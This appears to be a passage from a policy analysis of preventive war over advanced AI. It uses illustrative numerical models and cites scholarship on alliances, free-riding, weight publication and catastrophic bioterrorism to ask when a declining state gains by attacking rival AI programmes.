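The leading state can try to avert an attack by protecting its AI industry, threatening to retaliate or reassuring its rivals. Mueller examines all three in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Protection is expensive, and because some attacks cost very little, a rival may try them even if they will probably fail. Retaliating in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it may willingly sacrifice its own weaker programme to cripple the leader's. A rival that expects to stay unidentified has even less to fear, though an attack small enough to hide may do less damage. Reassurance can conflict with protection, because a state that reassures its rivals by leaving its data centres vulnerable can't also make them hard to attack.

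Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* objects that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether the leading state could earn some of that trust. It proposes doing so through costly signals and foreclosure guarantees. Costly signals make certain choices damaging to the state that sends them, as when a government stakes its reputation on a public promise. Foreclosure guarantees make it difficult or impossible for the leading state to threaten other countries' survival, even if it later wants to. The paper's practical suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI developers set for their models.

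These promises face two problems. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. The leading state's intentions may also change, either because new people take office or because the prospect of overwhelming power changes those already in office.

Promises of restraint can still help if rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival sees an even chance that AI can give a state a decisive advantage, an even chance that the United States would then get it, and an even chance that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The combined risk is one in eight. If American promises halve the last of these chances, the risk falls to one in sixteen, which might be low enough to prevent an attack. The promises only need to last until the rival catches up, so they are easier to believe when knowledge spreads quickly.

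Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States keep up in AI, improve its intelligence on rivals, and disperse and harden its own AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja give nearly opposite advice on hardening, because they think rivals could see it as a drastic escalation. The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly power could shift. If AI brings many small and uneven gains, as Mazarr expects, hardening data centres mainly makes attacks less tempting. If AI that improves itself could produce a decisive lead within months, hardening could protect the project that rivals most need to stop.

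*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. In terms of the delay model, a successful countermeasure reduces the stake, g, instead of postponing the loss, so it remains useful after R has copied or rebuilt whatever it needs. But D has to pay for its defences before it knows which capabilities it will face. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist giving up efficiency for resilience if they aren't convinced of the need.

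## Attacking one rival when many hold the capability

So far, the declining state, D, has faced a single rising state, R. But knowledge that others can copy is unlikely to stay with one rival for long, and attacking R does not directly affect anyone else who has the same files. Whether D still has a reason to attack depends on how the threats from different holders combine. Perhaps only D's strongest rival matters, or each holder adds its own share of the danger, or any single holder could do the full harm. The numbers below are only illustrative.

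### How the threats add up

If D fears being dominated, only its strongest rival matters, because a state that can defend itself against the strongest can defend itself against the rest. However much an attack damages R, it therefore gains D no more time than the gap between R and the next rival. Suppose an attack would delay R by five years, but a second rival is nine months behind R. D gains only nine months before it faces the same problem again. With the stake and discount factor used earlier, that is worth 0.19 of one year's prize, compared with 1.16 for the full five years.

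D does better if the second rival is friendly, or if it can advance only by copying R, because stopping R would then stop both. Otherwise, to gain five years, D would have to hold back every rival that would acquire the capability within that time.

For some threats, the total harm is the sum of the harm each holder does. For example, several states might use AI to steal from D's companies. If ten states each cause a tenth of D's yearly loss, delaying one of them for five years is worth 0.12. If one state causes 60 per cent of the loss, delaying it is worth 0.70, which might justify an attack. But if thieves elsewhere commit half the thefts that the delayed state would have committed, the 0.70 falls to 0.35.

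Attacking one holder achieves least when any single holder could do the full harm, for instance by releasing an engineered disease. Suppose each of ten holders has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing that harm in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 18.3 per cent, and eliminating one holder lowers it to 16.6 per cent. With a hundred holders, eliminating one lowers it from 86.7 to 86.5 per cent.

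The exception is a holder that is far more dangerous than the others. If one holder has a 20 per cent chance a year of causing the disaster and the other nine have half a per cent each, eliminating it cuts the total yearly risk from 24 to 4 per cent. But D would have to identify that holder by its intentions, which are harder to observe than data centres.

### Trying to hold back everyone

D could instead attack all the holders. If it has a 90 per cent chance of holding back each of ten, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of holding back all ten. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99 per cent chance with each.

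Even if every attack succeeds, some holders will recover sooner than others. Suppose D strikes eight programmes, and each has a constant chance of recovering in any given month, with an average recovery time of two years. The first will recover after about three months on average. If one holder is enough to do the harm, D gains only those three months, worth less than 0.07, and loses 3.2 from the strikes, at 0.4 each. The same is true if only the strongest rival matters and the first programme to recover is as strong as R was. The strikes are more useful if each holder adds its own share of the harm, because each is still out of action for two years on average.

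Assuming a constant recovery rate exaggerates the problem, since it makes a programme as likely to recover in its first month as in its twentieth. If each programme took between 18 and 30 months to rebuild, with every length equally likely, the first would recover after about 19 months. That estimate fits programmes that all have to construct a building, while the three-month figure fits those that might find a backup or a new supplier at any time.

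Holders are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because they may all buy chips from the same company or use the same published model. The next table keeps D's chance with each of ten holders at 90 per cent and changes only how closely the outcomes are linked.

| How the outcomes are linked | Chance that D holds back all ten |
| --- | --- |
| Each is independent | 35% |
| Half the time, one event decides all ten | 62% |
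| One event always decides all ten | 90% |

Links of this kind help D if it has to stop every holder, because its failures tend to happen together. They don't change the average number of holders that escape, which is one in every row, so they make little difference when each holder adds its own share. If all the holders depend on one supplier, that supplier may be a better target than any of them, and D may be able to cut off the supply without a war.

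Links between the holders work against D. If the first programme to recover shares what it has with the other seven, and they lack only files, all eight are back after three months instead of two years on average. Sharing helps much less if the others still need chips.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon takes this reasoning to its conclusion. If AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He thinks this assumption makes it very hard to discuss policy usefully, and prefers to ask what even a very capable AI could not do.

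### Who pays for the attack and who gains

When several states feel threatened by R, they all benefit if one of them attacks it, but only that state bears the losses from attacking. Suppose four states would each gain 0.26 from delaying R by a year, and the attacker would lose 0.40 by striking. The delay would be worth 1.04 to the four together, but a state that attacked alone would lose 0.14 overall.

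States may hesitate to attack R even when a strike is worthwhile for each of them. If a strike delays R by two years, the attacker has a net gain of 0.10, but a state that lets another attack gains 0.50. A state facing R alone would certainly attack. If two states decide separately and are equally willing to rely on each other to attack, the chance that at least one attacks is 36 per cent. With four states, it is 26 per cent.

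States can overcome this problem by sharing the costs, as when allies paid most of the American costs of the 1991 war against Iraq. They can also recruit a state that has other reasons to fight. But the larger the group, the easier it is for a member to avoid paying its share.

R may also find it harder to give every state enough to make it refrain. The 0.27 it holds this year is enough for one state that needs 0.10, but not for three that each need that much. Gallop (2016) describes a related difficulty, in which three players want such different things that no agreement will keep all of them from fighting. War can then occur even without the commitment problem or hidden information.

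Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* reaches a more hopeful result with a one-period, three-player model that has no hidden information. War never occurs in the model, but the threat of war determines who allies with whom. A strong ally lets a state threaten outsiders more effectively but also demands a larger share of the alliance's gains. Because there is only one period, R cannot grow stronger later, so the model leaves out the fear that drives preventive war.

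An attack also changes D's position relative to states that stay out of the war. Suppose D, R and a bystander each have a strength of 10, and a war reduces D's strength by 1 and R's by 3. D's share of the three states' combined strength rises from 33 to 35 per cent, while the bystander's rises from 33 to 38. D is now stronger than R but weaker than the bystander. If the bystander was also working on the capability that D feared, D may have given up strength to change which rival reaches it first.

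The bystander may take advantage of the war while it is still being fought. Tarar (2023), in *Crisis Bargaining in the Shadow of Third-Party Opportunism*, notes that scholars have documented many cases in which a state pressed for gains while its rival was fighting someone else. Fear of this strongly influenced Britain's "two-power standard", which required a navy as large as the next two combined, and the American standard of being ready to fight two wars. A state that must hold forces back for a second rival has fewer to use against the first.

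### When war spreads from one pair to the rest

A war between D and R could also draw in everyone else. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman 2016) models any number of countries whose military strength changes over time, partly by chance and partly with how much they consume. Every country knows how strong the others are. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads through the whole network.

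In the model, war is "inevitable" only in the long run. If the yearly chance of a shift large enough to start a war were 1 per cent, the countries would still have a 37 per cent chance of a hundred years of peace. The result also seems to depend on wars eliminating the loser. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) counts Krainin and Wiseman's model among those in which a single hegemon eventually remains. Patience is a much weaker reason to fight if a defeated rival can recover, as R could after an attack that only delays it.

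When countries are less patient, Krainin and Wiseman find that peace is easier to keep if they are equally strong or if something preserves existing inequalities. Copying moves countries toward equality by helping weaker ones catch up, but it also prevents a leader from preserving its lead. The most dangerous time may therefore be while the knowledge is still spreading, when the leader can see its advantage disappearing and the followers have not yet caught up. The number of countries has no consistent effect, so war does not necessarily become more likely as more countries gain the capability.

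Dziubiński and colleagues explain when a state should attack and when it should let its rivals fight each other. In their model, the winner of a war takes all the loser's resources. If A and B are the resources of the two sides, one version gives A's chance of winning as

Aᵞ/(Aᵞ + Bᵞ)

where γ measures how much being richer helps. Suppose three rulers have 10 each. One of them can attack the other two in turn, or wait for them to fight and then attack the winner, who will have 20. If γ is 2, attacking in turn succeeds 40 per cent of the time and waiting only 20 per cent. If γ is 0.5, attacking succeeds 29 per cent of the time and waiting 41 per cent.

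When γ is above 1, every ruler wants to attack as soon as possible, and the fighting continues until only one is left. They want to attack early because they can use captured resources in the next war. A raid on laboratories captures no such resources, and the bystanders may also have access to any knowledge that D acquires from R. D would enter its next war weaker than before, so the other states would have more reason to wait and D would have less reason to start a war.

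The other holders might also conclude that they will be attacked next and join forces. If D has a strength of 12 and γ is 2, it has a 69 per cent chance of beating a rival with a strength of 8, but only a 36 per cent chance against two such rivals fighting together. Dziubiński and colleagues find that defensive alliances can restrain an aggressor. D might prevent such an alliance by convincing the others that its quarrel is only with R, but this would be difficult if it had justified the attack by citing the capability they all share.

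### If the target publishes what it has

R could respond to an attack by giving its model to other states or publishing the weights for anyone to download, which would take only one surviving copy and an internet connection. Before the attack, R had reason to keep the weights secret because they gave it an advantage. If it has lost most of its chips and can no longer use the model at scale, it has less reason to keep them secret.

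How much publication hurts D depends on what D feared. If D feared being dominated by R, publication might help, because D would get the model too and probably has more chips left than R to run it on. A bystander with plenty of chips would also benefit, possibly more than D. If each holder adds to the threat, publication hurts D by creating many new holders. The damage is greatest if any one holder could cause the disaster alone. In the example with ten equally dangerous holders, suppose the one that D attacks publishes its model, and a thousand small groups each then have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the disaster in a given year. The yearly risk rises from 18 per cent to 32 per cent.

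R could try to deter an attack by threatening to publish its model. The threat is not fully believable, because terrorists and hostile neighbours could use the model against R as well. It is more believable if R's developers already publish most of their models, or if R has given copies to people abroad who would release them without waiting for an order.

There is no obvious precedent for a state releasing a weapons technology in revenge. The closest cases involve sales, such as those by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. None of them had to attack or infiltrate Pakistan to get it. Khan needed a network of factories and middlemen, whereas R would only have to upload a file.

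The war can also spread skills that files don't contain. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that people in war zones learn how to use a technology under real conditions and get around an enemy's countermeasures, which they could not learn from openly available AI. Their example is drone warfare. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023, and cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. The attacks had already increased by the time of those reports, so Ukraine can't explain most of the rise. Also, only human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI.

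### Why one large rival might still matter

Counting everyone who has a copy of the weights may greatly exaggerate the number of serious rivals, because a few states and their companies own most of the compute needed to use the weights at scale. Suppose D has 50 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, R has 35 per cent, the next state has 10 per cent and everyone else shares the remaining 5 per cent. R then has 70 per cent as much capacity as D. If D destroys nine-tenths of R's capacity, D's strongest rival becomes the next state, which has only 20 per cent as much capacity as D. That would be a large change even if every state had identical weights.

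Concentration also widens the gap between R and the next rival. Open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, but the next state might need three years to build data centres like R's. If the threat depends on those data centres, D would gain the full 0.40 from a 19-month delay. If it depends only on having a good model, a rival six months behind R would limit D's gain to 0.13.

This is a good argument for treating R as the only target that matters when the danger comes from using AI at scale. But D would still risk heavy losses by attacking. A state with that much computing capacity is likely to have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and it would probably strike D's data centres in return. If D lost as large a share of its capacity as R did, the state with 10 per cent would become the strongest. Falling compute requirements would also bring some dangerous uses within reach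 of smaller holders while D was fighting R.

### When no state is the right target

Fearon worries most about holders of the capability who need very little scale to use it. He expects AI to affect physical security most by giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction, especially biological and chemical ones. He thinks that if AI let anyone make and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would obviously try. Even if only one person in 100 million wanted to, that would be 80 people.

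Fearon is slightly less concerned about states. They can deter each other and negotiate treaties, and a government that releases a disease has to keep its own population from catching it. A small group may have no territory or population to protect. So far, one obstacle for such groups has been that making and delivering an agent in large quantities is hard and gives the authorities more chances to notice. An agent that spread by itself would remove much of that obstacle, though he cites a review in which experts disagree about whether anyone can design an effective pandemic pathogen.

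A preventive war is poorly suited to this danger. The groups may live in many countries, including D, and the other governments may fear them as much as D does. Attacking one of those governments would weaken a state that could have helped find the groups. Force could still help, for example in raiding a known laboratory, but D would need to know about the group before the group acted.

Defence is more promising because it works whoever the attacker is. Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the rate of attempts, their chance of success and their severity. If faster detection halves the chance of success and better vaccines halve the severity, the expected harm falls by three-quarters. To get the same result by force, D would have to eliminate three-quarters of the groups, assuming all are equally dangerous. Kempkey and colleagues think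 AI-assisted planning is likely to increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success if terrorist groups gain access to capable AI. Physical obstacles still limit how severe the attacks can be.

States also have more reason to pay for their own defences than for an attack that benefits everyone. Britain, France and China each built nuclear forces early in the Cold War instead of relying entirely on a superpower partner. Some defences also help other countries, since a vaccine or an early warning can stop a disease before it crosses a border. Others may only divert attackers to a less protected country.

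States could also agree on limits. Fearon suggests that the United States and China might agree to contain AI tools for biological and chemical engineering, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects this to be much harder than the nuclear case, because wide scientific access to the same tools probably brings enormous benefits, and inspectors would struggle to spot forbidden work.

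Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, to distinguish military from civilian AI. Companies would have reason to join if governments paid more for compliant products or excluded other suppliers from their markets. The proposal is better suited to large developers than to a small group running a downloaded model. Miles Brundage, another contributor, accepts that some actors would stay outside any agreement, and recommends watching for misuse and making society more resilient.

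Limits on access to a model have to begin before anyone publishes it. After that, governments can still restrict some of the physical things a small group would need. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request, and those checks remain useful however many copies of the model exist.
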